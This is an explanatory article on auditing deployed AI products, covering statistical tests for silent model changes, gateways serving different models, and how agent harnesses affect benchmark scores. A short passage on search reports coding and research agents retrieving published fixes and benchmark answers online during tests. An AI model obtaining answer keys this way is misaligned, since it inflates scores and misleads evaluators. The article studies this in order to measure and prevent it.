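In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, before and after it published its own fact checks. Several models gave misinformation both times. Comparing the two rounds can show whether a product uses a correction once one is available. The trial also found more misinformation than the benchmark did, probably because it asked about fresh rumours rather than established civic topics.

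### Choosing questions and answer keys

| | Rufus audit | Tow Center test | Full Fact benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 30 published by Amazon, each in 24 versions | Passages from 200 articles, ten per publisher | 22 chosen by Full Fact |
| Answer key | Product pages and graders' factual knowledge | The known source of each passage | Benchmark answers written by fact checkers |
| Repetition | None, after trial repeats gave the same response | None | Daily for ten weeks |
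| Access surface | Amazon's phone app | Consumer search products, free and paid | Not specified on the project page |

None of the three tests used a random sample of what customers ask. The Rufus test used questions Amazon had chosen to publicise, so Rufus may make more mistakes on ordinary ones. Full Fact chose subjects on which a wrong answer could affect someone's rights or benefits. The error rates are therefore most useful for comparing products, or dialects, on the same questions, and do not estimate the share of all answers that are wrong.

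The least certain part of the Full Fact comparison is whether its questions go through the apps or an API. Its project page, *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, refers to "language models" and does not specify which. Suzgun and Zou's article does not specify this either. It describes the six systems as "user-facing", but the only detail it gives about access is that the queries came from servers in the United States.

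The user's location can also affect which pages a product finds and which answer is correct. A product that estimates location may find different pages for someone in Delhi than for a server in the United States, and Suzgun and Zou acknowledge that their setup may have increased the use of English sources. A question about prescription charges has different answers in England and Scotland. A tester can state the place in the question, which makes grading easier, or leave it out, as many users do, and check whether the product asks for it.

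The answer key should also specify when a product should decline to answer. The Tow Center researchers expected products to decline when a publisher had blocked their crawlers. But Perplexity Pro identified nearly a third of 90 passages from articles it should not have been able to read. These answers were correct under the grading scale, though they may have come from blocked pages or from legitimate copies elsewhere. Testing both accuracy and whether products comply with publishers' wishes would therefore require two separate scores for each answer.

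Web pages change, so testers of live products should also save each page they used to write the answer key. Otherwise, nobody can tell later whether Rufus misread a jacket's washing instructions or the seller changed them.

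## Checking which model is being served and when it changes

Between two tests of a product, web pages can change, and the vendor can also replace the model or the software around it. An outsider therefore needs to know whether an old test result still describes the system customers use. Two reviews in 2026 examined vendors' own documentation for this information.

### What vendors publish

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, covers seven companies that develop models and six that host them. It examines whether an outsider could connect a published safety evaluation to the system being served. This would require a statement of which version the developer evaluated, an identifier in the API for the version now answering, and a clear account of which changes in behaviour lead to a new evaluation or limit the old safety claims.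 None of the 13 providers met the full standard.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, scored nine developers with public APIs and seven hosts. They define a silent update as a change that the vendor does not publicly link to a named version and a date. The change can affect the model, the system prompt, a safety filter or the router. Their scorecard for developers has 29 questions worth up to 37 points. OpenAI got the most points (23) and Meta the fewest (8). Cohere got 22 points, but its percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's because the questions about chatbots did not apply to Cohere.

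| What the developer provides | Developers |
|---|---|
| Dated or numbered versions in the API | 9 of 9 |
| Release notes or a changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 of 9 |
| A list of the dated version behind each general model name | 2 of 9 |
| The exact version used in the safety evaluation | 1 of 9 |
| A way to match an API answer to the evaluation of the version that wrote it | 0 of 9 |
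| The dated version behind the company's chatbot | 0 of 7 |

OpenAI's 40-page system card for GPT-5 gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". It does not state whether OpenAI tested gpt-5-2025-08-07, a version the API offers, so readers cannot tell whether the scores apply to that version. Anthropic earned the single point for naming the evaluated version because its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 says the company tested the final released model. However, some of the figures in that card are the highest result across several internal versions, and customers cannot verify that the API serves the model it names.

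As with OpenAI's endpoints, the model behind a name can also change while the name stays the same. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten releases in 19 months, though it documented those changes in its release notes.

Replicate, a model host, comes closest to a solution. It labels each deployment with a content hash, a code calculated from the files, so that different files produce different codes. The customer still has to trust that Replicate's servers run the files the hash describes, so Abraham and Bucknall go slightly too far when they write that an evaluator can use the hash to verify that the served model is identical to the tested one.

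One person did all the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence for each score. The scores measure disclosure, so a low score does not show that a company changed anything. Outsiders have to examine the model's answers to find changes.

### Model equality testing

Open models such as Meta's Llama are the easiest to check because anyone can download the weights. Many companies sell access to Llama through an API, and some save money by quantizing it, which means storing the weights with less precision. A tester can run the original model and compare its answers with the API's.

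Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the reference model *P* and the API *Q* give every possible answer with the same probability:

H₀: *P*(*answer* | *prompt*) = *Q*(*answer* | *prompt*)

Nobody can check every possible answer, so the test measures whether answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources. The statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

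MMD = *S*(*reference*, *reference*) + *S*(*API*, *API*) − 2 × *S*(*reference*, *API*)

Here *S* is the average similarity between two answers to the same prompt. Gao and colleagues measured similarity by counting the positions at which two texts have the same character. If the reference and the API run the same model, the three averages are about equal, so the MMD is close to zero.

Suppose the prompt asks for a three-letter word. The reference returns "cat", "cat", "cat" and "car", and the API returns "dog", "dog", "dog" and "dig". Each set contains six pairs, of which three match on all three letters and three match on two, so the average similarity within each set is 0.83. No reference word shares a letter with an API word in the same position, so the similarity between the sets is zero. The MMD is 0.83 + 0.83 − 0, or 1.67 if the averages are not rounded before adding.

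To find out how often chance would produce such a value, the tester pools the eight answers and divides them into two groups of four in every possible way. Of the 70 divisions, only the original and the one that swaps its two groups give an MMD as high as 1.67. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or 0.029, and a tester who uses a 5% threshold rejects the null hypothesis. Real tests involve too many divisions to try them all, so the software tries a random sample.

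In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (API addresses that each serve one model) at nine companies selling four Llama models. They used a 1% threshold and rejected an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision model and a common 16-bit version. They repeated each test ten times and flagged an endpoint if at least half of the tests rejected it. They flagged 11 endpoints, including all of Perplexity's. It is very unlikely that so many would be flagged by chance. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of its authors, co-founded Together AI.

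A flag means that the answers differ, but not necessarily that they are worse. On coding problems, the size of the MMD explained only 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. The test can also miss changes. In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, it typically detected an altered model 77% of the time, but it did much worse at telling a 16-bit version from the full-precision one.

### The rank-based uniformity test

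A company that receives the same question ten times may recognise a test and answer with the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, therefore designed a test that asks the API each question only once and uses questions from real chatbot users.

The tester uses the reference model to score how surprising the API's answer is. For every token in the answer, the reference model has a list of possible tokens, from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the answer's positions on these lists, so an answer full of unlikely words gets a high score. The tester also has the reference model write *m* answers to the same question, scores them in the same way, and calculates the API answer's rank among them:

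*r* = (*lower* + *U* × *equal*) / *m*

*Lower* is the number of reference answers with a lower score, *equal* is the number with the same score, and *U* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. An API answer that scores higher than 62 of 100 reference answers and ties with none has a rank of 0.62.

The null hypothesis is again that the API and the reference give the same answers with the same probabilities. If so, the rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the ranks for many questions should be spread evenly. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from an even spread:

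ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎]²

Here *n* is the number of questions and *r*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*th smallest rank. With four questions, perfectly even ranks would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks of 0.15, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90 are close to these and give ω² = 0.02. Ranks of 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 give ω² = 0.87, because the API's answers are nearly always more surprising than the reference model's.

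The tester rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below 0.05. With four questions, that happens when ω² is above about 0.45, so only the second set of ranks would count as evidence of a different model.

Zhu and colleagues used 100 questions and 100 reference answers to each. With the same number of API calls, their test usually detected more substitutions than model equality testing did. But of the three models the researchers quantized, neither test reliably detected the 8-bit versions of two, Gemma and Mistral. An endpoint that passes may therefore still be running a cheaper, quantized version.

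### False alarms from added instructions

Both tests compare text, and a company that adds its own system prompt changes the text even if it runs the genuine model. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, measured how often this leads to a false accusation. They ran five small open models with three system prompts: a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant.", and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. They compared each model's results with those from the same model without a system prompt. The weights were identical, so every rejection counted as a false positive.

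| Test | Single space | Short prompt | Long prompt | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| AgentProv | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 15 (7%) |

AgentProv, their own test, compares models by the tools they choose rather than by their text. It offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar tools with different names, and records which one the model picks. The tester repeats 20 such choices 50 times each and compares the frequencies with those of a reference model, again using an MMD and random reshuffling. Models acquire preferences for particular tools during training, and a short system prompt rarely changes these preferences. The test also distinguished all 630 pairs of different models that the team tried.

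The false-positive rates are imprecise because they come from only 15 comparisons. One error in 15 is compatible with a true rate as high as 32%. All five models were also tiny by current standards, with fewer than two billion parameters.

Whether these rejections are errors depends on what the tester wants to know. The two older tests check whether the answers have the same probabilities, which a system prompt can change, so the mistake is to conclude from a rejection that the company replaced the model. Someone who relies on a product's answers would also want to know about a new system prompt, and AgentProv would probably miss many such changes.

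Formatting can cause a similar mistake. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing and running models, the API left out the space at the start of each answer. This shifted every character by one position, so model equality testing rejected the endpoint every time. After they restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues also tried the three tests on nine endpoints sold through OpenRouter, which resells access to many models. AgentProv accepted seven, the rank test two and model equality testing one. Five of the endpoints reported more input tokens than the team had sent, which suggests hidden instructions. Nobody outside knows which models the endpoints ran, so the results cannot show which test was right.

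### Ten API gateways

The reference can also be a closed model served through its vendor's official API. A tester can compare its answers with those from API gateways, companies that resell access to closed models from several vendors. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten gateways this way in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, but did not name them.

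Their software, GateScope, sends 55 questions about mathematics, science, geography and recent events. It measures features of each answer, such as its correctness, number of reasoning steps and use of mathematical notation. The team used answers from official APIs to train a classifier for each of 24 models, then measured how many of a gateway's answers resembled those of the model the customer had requested.

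| Model requested | Gateways tested | Official API, answers recognised (%) | Gateways, lowest to highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 98 | 47 to 95 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 97 | 13 to 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 96 | 55 to 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 6 | 97 | 58 to 97 |

Each percentage is based on 275 answers, so chance cannot explain a fall from 97% to 13%. A cheaper model is a plausible explanation. But the classifiers were trained on answers from official APIs, so a gateway's own instructions or settings could also make genuine GPT-5 answers harder to recognise.

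Lin and colleagues also ran a 25-turn conversation in which they gave the model an identity and a user preference, changed the preference midway, and asked about both at the end. GPT-4o passed the check at turn 24 in all five conversations through the official API, but in only one of five through one of the gateways. That gateway may have used another model or deleted earlier messages to save money. Eight of the ten gateways charged the correct amount for GPT-4o. Another charged 7.6% too much, and the last charged $11.09 for usage that should have cost $6.81 at its own published prices.

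### A closed product's own past as the reference

A tester can check a gateway against OpenAI's API, which is the authoritative source for OpenAI's models. Outsiders have no such reference for ChatGPT, because OpenAI does not publish the weights and its API does not reproduce the app. They therefore can't test whether ChatGPT is serving the "right" system, but they can test whether its behavior has changed. Model equality testing works for this if the tester uses answers collected on an earlier date as the reference.

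*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) was an early comparison of this kind and tested versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. OpenAI had labelled these as different versions, so the study measured the effect of known updates, not silent ones. Benchmarks are also an expensive way to watch for changes. A later project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and shut down after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

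Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper method for APIs that return token probabilities. They sent "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. These vary slightly even when nothing has changed, partly because the servers process requests in batches. The team therefore reported a change only when the difference between two consecutive days was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models and none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

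Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter reveal these probabilities. In a follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) used only the output tokens. They set the temperature to zero, which normally makes a model choose its most likely token every time, and searched for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied. On such a prompt, a model might begin with "yes" half the time and "no" the other half. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that the model gives the same answer every time.

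Suppose a tester sends five such prompts three times each. If the model is still equally likely to give either of two replies to each prompt, all three replies to a given prompt will match 25% of the time, but this will happen for all five prompts only 0.1% of the time. The team monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. In one case, Together AI had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to a different model, a change confirmed in its changelog.

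Neither method works in a typical chat app, because the app does not display token probabilities or let the customer set the temperature. Testers of these apps have to compare whole answers instead.

### A worked example of change detection

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for evaluating deployed AI systems, propose a simple drift statistic. It is the share of requests that have a different outcome in two consecutive versions of a system:

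*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is the outcome of request *x* in version *t*, such as an answer or a refusal. An outsider doesn't know when a new version begins, so the tester has to use dates instead of versions. The outcome can also vary by chance, so the tester first has to measure *D* while the product is stable.

Suppose a tester puts the same 200 questions to a chat app every day for ten days, using the same account settings and a new chat for each question. The tester labels each response as a full answer, a partial answer or a refusal, and compares each day's labels with those from the day before. In the nine comparisons, between 8 and 17 labels differ, with an average of 12. The normal value of *D* is therefore 12/200, or 6%.

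On the eleventh day, 30 labels differ from the previous day's, and *D* rises to 15%. If each of the 200 questions has a 6% chance of a different label, the expected count is 12, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.06 × 0.94), or 3.4. A count of 30 is more than five standard deviations above 12, so chance is a poor explanation.

The day 12 results show whether the change lasts. If about 12 labels differ from day 11's and about 30 from day 10's, the product has probably changed to a new state. If the answers return to those of day 10, a temporary fault is more likely.

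The threshold for an alarm has to be strict. A tester who compares answers every day for a year and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time can expect about 18 of them.

*D* does not show whether the product got better or worse. If 20 of the 30 responses changed from full answers to refusals and 10 changed the other way, the refusal rate rose by five percentage points. If 15 changed in each direction, the refusal rate stayed the same, even though *D* is 15% in both cases. Abbas and colleagues also point out that *D* misses changes within a category. A right answer that becomes a wrong one still counts as an answer, so the tester needs to grade correctness separately.

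### Why a detected change does not identify its cause

Changes in a model's output can have very different causes. In 2025, Grok's answers on the social network X changed three times because someone had altered the system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a faulty update for the third. Faults in the serving software changed the output at Anthropic, and a new model changed it at Together AI. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues also found a case in which the words changed but their probabilities did not, probably because the host had altered how it converts tokens into text.

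A tester can narrow down the causes of a change by sending the same questions to the app and the API every day. If only the app changes, the likely causes are its instructions, filters, router or model version. If both change on the same day, they probably share the component responsible, though the vendor may have updated two things at once. If the tester also sorts the questions by subject, a change limited to sensitive ones suggests a new filter or safety rerouting, but retraining the model could have the same effect.

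Dated announcements can make one explanation for a change more likely. For example, an announced update probably reversed GPT-5's behaviour in the Princeton team's two API tests. Asking companies directly has been less useful. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues contacted four providers about suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

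Abraham and Bucknall propose that vendors publish a record of each change to a component, such as the system prompt, a filter or the router, within a fixed period of making it. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, a position paper, proposes that the conference require researchers to include a small set of test prompts with any paper whose main claims depend on a hosted API. Each prompt would check something that should stay the same, such as the format of an answer or the refusal of a particular request. Other researchers could then rerun the prompts before trying to reproduce the paper's results.

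## Research and coding agents sold as finished products

A packaged agent has more parts that can change than a chat app. Products such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the deep-research modes of chat apps work through a task in many steps, reading files, running code or searching the web, and deliver a program or a report. The vendor writes the harness around the model, including the rules for what to drop when a conversation gets too long.

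Harnesses can differ in how much they direct the model. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes Claude Code as leading the model through fixed phases of research, implementation and checking. Codex left the order of work to the model and relied on the operating system to contain mistakes, though it later adopted more structure and some of Claude Code's interfaces.

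The score of such a product has four parts:

*score* = *model* + *harness* + *fit* + *chance*

*Fit* is the gain or loss from pairing a particular model with a particular harness, such as a gain from the vendor training its model to use the vendor's own tools. On *EverydayBench* (2026), a set of 77 everyday digital tasks, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 passed 42 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra passed 38. Both the model and the harness differed, so nobody can attribute the four-task gap to either one. *Scientist World* (2026), a test of AI research agents, therefore compares each model and its harness as a unit.

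To isolate the effect of the harness, a tester has to run the same model in two products, so at least one must accept another vendor's model. GitHub Copilot offers models from several vendors. Claude Code and Codex can run each other's models through a gateway that translates between the vendors' request formats, as in *Skill Roulette* (2026), though the gateway adds another difference between the setups. An outsider can score a deep-research product that runs only its vendor's models, but can't separate the effect of its harness from that of its model.

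### Six models in four products

*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor on 94 tasks from seven companies. In one task, the agent had to pick six job candidates from 24 résumés. In others, it had to produce an investment report or find the cheapest hardware that met a buyer's requirements. The overall score, from 0 to 100, is the average of the scores in six professional fields, weighted equally.

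The team ran 14 of the 24 possible pairings of six models and four products, chosen for their popularity and to limit the cost. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code took an average of 14 minutes per task, or about 22 hours for all the tasks.

| Model | Claude Code | Codex | GitHub Copilot | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.4 | 53.5 | 61.3 | 61.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.5 | 47.6 | 54.9 | – |
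| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.8 | – | 49.9 | – |
| GLM-5 | 48.7 | 49.9 | – | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.9 | 43.1 | – | – |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.9 | – | – | – |

Opus scored 11 points lower in Codex than in Claude Code, and GPT-5.2 scored 15 points higher in Copilot than in Claude Code. For the other three models that ran in two products, the difference was about one point.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the choice of harness matters as much as the choice of model, but the model mattered more in the fairest comparison their results allow. That comparison uses Opus and GPT-5.2, the only models that ran in the same three products. Averaged over Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, Opus scored 12.4 points higher than GPT-5.2. Averaged over the two models, the products differed by at most 7.6 points, from 50.5 for Codex to 58.1 for Copilot. The fit between model and harness was also important, since Opus led GPT-5.2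 by 25 points in Claude Code but by only about six in each of the other two.

The products can't be ranked because of the missing pairings. The simple average of each column puts Cursor first (61.9) and Claude Code last (48.0), although Claude Code did better than Cursor with Opus, the one model they shared. Claude Code's average is low because it includes weaker models that were not tested in Cursor. Cursor was tested only with Opus, so the results also don't show whether it suits other models. Some gaps are unavoidable. *DAR* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about rules, leaves out every pairing that the harness does not natively support.

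Lu and colleagues ran only the best pairing more than once. The paper gives 64.41 ± 1.83 as a 95% interval, but 1.83 points is the standard deviation of the three runs. The usual 95% interval for the mean of three runs would be ±4.5 points (4.30 × 1.83 / √3). If the other pairings vary by a similar amount, chance could explain why Opus scored slightly higher in Claude Code than in Cursor and Copilot, but not why it scored 11 points lower in Codex.

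Opus 4.6, one of the models being tested, graded many of the tasks. It agreed with two human experts on 85% and 90% of 1,000 grading decisions, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. A bias toward its own writing could widen Opus's lead over GPT-5.2, but it would not explain why Opus did worse in one product than another. GPT-5.2's scores also differed between products in procurement, where software checked most of the answers. It scored 40 in Claude Code and 74 in Copilot.

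### Harness swaps compared with reruns

An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so a difference between two harnesses should be compared with the variation between identical runs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code and two open-source harnesses, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent, then reran every model with nothing changed. The main tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs whose fixes can be checked with the projects' own tests.

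On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed a median of 13% of outcomes, and so did rerunning the same harness. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36, 37 and 36 tasks in three Claude Code runs, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On a set of 445 tasks, eight of the twelve differences between two harnesses were within five points.

OpenCode's scores stood out with two models. With Qwen3.8-27B, it scored eight to nine points lower than the other agents, probably because it did not continue answers that reached the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. Someone who tested OpenCode with only one of these models would have judged it differently depending on which one they used.

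These results do not contradict *AlphaEval*, which tested other products, mostly on tasks outside software. Liu and Han also set reasoning effort to high in all three harnesses where the model allowed it, while Lu and colleagues kept each product's defaults. Some of the differences *AlphaEval* found may therefore come from a setting that customers can change. Vendors also change these defaults, as Anthropic did when it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026.

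*EverydayBench*, whose tasks are closer to those in *AlphaEval*, also found a large difference between agents running the same model. With GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex passed 25 of the 77 tasks and Qwen Code passed 10. With the newer GPT-6 Sol, the gap shrank to 30 against 25, a difference that could be due to chance.

Many evaluations use too few tasks. According to Liu and Han, a comparison on 45 tasks detects a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it detects a five-point difference about four times in five.

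Harnesses running the same model can differ much more in cost than in success rate. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by at most eight percentage points, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. The difference in cost would probably be smaller, because OpenCode's total includes cached tokens, which vendors usually sell at a discount. Liu and Han tested other harnesses and models and priced each kind of token separately. In their results, the most expensive harness sometimes cost less than 10% more than the cheapest and sometimes three to four times as much.

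### Three research agents on consulting tasks

No test suite can automatically check a research report, so the choice of scoring rule matters more. Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, used 70 prompts written by management consultants. Each came with two to four files, and many contained traps, such as a footnote that contradicts the main text. OpenAI's o3-deep-research, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro deep-research and Claude Opus 4.6 with web search each answered every prompt once, giving 210 responses. The team used all three through APIs, so it did not test the Claude app's research mode.

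Each response went through about 15 yes-or-no checks. An expert also rated five qualities from 0 to 3: data accuracy, reasoning, relevance, execution and format. If *V* is the percentage of checks passed and *r* is the average rating, then:

*relaxed score* = 0.5 × *V* + 0.5 × 100 × *r* / 3

The strict score is the same, except that it falls to zero if any of the five ratings is zero. An acceptable response must have no zero ratings, an *r* of at least 2.5 and a *V* of at least 80%.

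Suppose one report passes 90% of the checks and gets quality ratings of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 0. Its relaxed score is 45 + 40, or 85, and its strict score is zero. A second report that passes half the checks and gets a 1 for every quality scores 42 under both rules, so only the strict rule ranks it higher. The strict rule makes sense if the zero was for invented data, but less so if it was for poor formatting.

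| Measure | o3 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict score | 61.4 | 52.6 | 38.5 |
| Relaxed score | 61.5 | 57.2 | 50.2 |
| Prompts won, with ties shared | 24.8 | 26.3 | 18.8 |
| Strict score, 18 prompts with complex formats | 59.1 | 68.0 | 12.8 |
| Strict score, 13 prompts with unstated steps | 46.7 | 19.5 | 65.0 |
| Acceptable responses (%) | 15.7 | 12.9 | 12.9 |

OpenAI's o3 had the best average score under both rules, while Gemini won the most individual prompts. Claude was best at problems that required working out steps the prompt did not list. Only o3's lead over Claude on the strict score was statistically significant, so its lead over Gemini could be due to chance.

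The acceptance rates are too close to rank the agents. o3 gave 11 acceptable responses, and Gemini and Claude gave nine each. The 95% interval runs from about 9% to 26% for o3 and from about 7% to 23% for the others. A test would need about 2,400 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size, assuming that exactly one of the two agents being compared gives an acceptable response on a quarter of prompts. Experts rejected more than four in five reports from every agent, which is still useful for a customer to know.

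Judging by the paper's own numbers, o3's failures were severe, though the paper describes them as mild. Seven of o3's responses had at least one zero, and o3 received 35 zeros in total, so all seven must have had zeros for all five qualities. They also passed almost none of the checks, since o3's average barely rises under the relaxed rule. Such complete failures look more like crashed or empty runs than weak reports. Without them, o3's strict score would be 68.3, so retrying failed runs could change the result considerably.

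The way an agent is connected to the test can also affect its score. Experts' comments suggested that Claude had not read the supplied files on 27 prompts, compared with three for o3. In an earlier version of the study, o3's count was 20. The paper attributes the drop to variation between runs, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large change. A change in the test software or in OpenAI's service is a better explanation, and a similar fault may have lowered Claude's score.

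### Test answers found through search

An agent with live search may find the answers to a public benchmark online. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agent downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of DeepSeek and Qwen attempts. They discarded those runs and blocked internet access. The daily news tests reduced the risk by asking about articles published the same day, but most benchmarks stay online for years.

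In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this contamination on six medical benchmarks. They distinguish search results that point to a benchmark, pages that contain a question's text, and pages that contain both the question and its answer. Most of their tests used Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent that shows every search it runs and page it opens.

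The agent found explicit answers to about 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions, but to 3% or less of those in four of the other five benchmarks. On MedMCQA, the agent's provisional answer was right 19% of the time just before it opened a page containing an explicit answer and 79% of the time just afterwards.

The effect on total scores was smaller. The paper estimates that contamination added up to 4% on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. That matches the gap between the score on all 149 (24.8%) and the score on those for which no benchmark page appeared in the search results (20.8%). But the agent found explicit answers to only three questions, which could add at most two points. The two groups of questions may have differed in difficulty.

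On MedMCQA, the agent got about 95% of the leaked questions right and 85% of the rest. If both groups were equally hard, the leaks raised its overall score by about two and a half points.

Closed products show testers less of how they reach an answer. For Gemini Deep Research, the researchers could see the final answer, a summary and the list of pages visited, but not the searches or intermediate steps. On 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a US medical exam benchmark, Gemini visited a page with both the question and the answer. Yet it scored 99% with search and 97% without, so most of these leaks cannot have changed its answer. The number of leaks alone is therefore a poor measure of how much they inflate the score, and testers should also compare scores with search on and off, if the product allows it.

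If a model can search only a fixed collection of documents, it can't find an answer key online, though it may still have learned the answers in training. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pairs 830 difficult questions with a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. Every model searches the same documents with a search tool the tester chooses, so anyone can repeat the test later.

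Testing on a fixed collection also removes the product's own search engine, which may be one of the main reasons to buy it. When Chen and colleagues replaced a keyword search with one based on meaning, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 70.1%. Changing the search can also change how models rank. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat GPT-4.1 with the keyword search, 19.0% to 14.6%, but lost with the meaning-based search, 28.7% to 35.4%. A fixed collection is therefore good for comparing models' research skills, but a customer choosing between finished products also needs a test with live search.

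### Labels for unlike systems

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than 2,400 scientific research problems from the Allen Institute for AI, includes both kinds of system in one set of results. It labels each agent by how open it is and whether it used the tools supplied with the test.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Openness: open source, open weights | Anyone can obtain the agent's code and the model | Smolagents Coder with Llama 4 Scout |
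| Openness: open source, closed weights | The code is public but the model is not | ReAct with GPT-5 |
| Openness: closed, with an API | Outsiders can send requests by script | Perplexity Sonar Deep Research |
| Openness: closed, interface only | Outsiders have to use the app | OpenAI Deep Research |
| Tools: standard | The agent uses only the supplied tools | ReAct |
| Tools: custom interface | The agent reaches the same documents or computing environment through its own tools | Asta Scholar QA |
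| Tools: fully custom | The agent uses other tools or sources | OpenAI Deep Research |

The tool label is especially useful for literature questions. The standard search tool hides papers published after a cutoff date, so newer papers can't affect the results. A product with its own search may find them, which could help it or lead it to answers that don't match the answer key.

On computer science questions that need long answers, ReAct with GPT-5 scored 79.8 and Perplexity Sonar Deep Research scored 67.3. ReAct is a simple harness that alternates between reasoning and using tools. Readers can tell from the labels that the gap may come from the search systems as well as the agents, but not how much each contributed.

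The tables also give each answer's cost, where known. The team calculates costs from a frozen price list, so a later price cut does not make an older agent look expensive. It also saved the closed products' answers so others can regrade them. The Allen Institute built the Asta agents, which rank near the top of its own benchmark.

### What to record about each run

The labels describe the type of system but not the conditions of a particular run. A report on a packaged agent should also record the following:

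| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Product version | The harness version and the model name for every pairing |
| Plan | The subscription or API tier and its usage limits |
| Date | When each run started and ended |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, tools, permissions, internet access and any gateway |
| Time | Average and spread per task, plus any time limit |
| Cost | Fresh input, cached input and output tokens, with a dated price list |
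| Retries | The number of attempts, the reason for each, and which result counted |
| Human interventions | Every approval, clarification, correction or restart |
| Traces | Tool calls, searches, pages visited, files and final output |

Product versions can differ even within one study. In *AlphaEval*, Codex 0.111.0 ran GPT-5.2 and Opus, but the older 0.80.0 ran GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 because of compatibility problems. The team disclosed this, so readers know that comparisons between the first pair of models and the second also involve two versions of the harness.

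*Skill Roulette* is a good example of how to report settings. It names Claude Code 2.1.296 and Codex 0.162.1 and gives the default reasoning effort on 10 October 2026, which was medium for Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code and low for GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex. *Scientist World* instead used the extra-high setting or the highest available. A score at default settings shows what most customers get and is not interchangeable with a score at maximum settings, which shows what the product can do.

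Researchers also differ in how they count runs that fail for technical reasons. Liu and Han drop a run from the total if the testing infrastructure failed, while Vats and Golev count it as unsolved. If an agent passes 40 of 100 tasks and ten of the other runs crash because of the test server, it scores 44% under the first rule and 40% under the second. Reporting the raw counts lets readers apply either rule.

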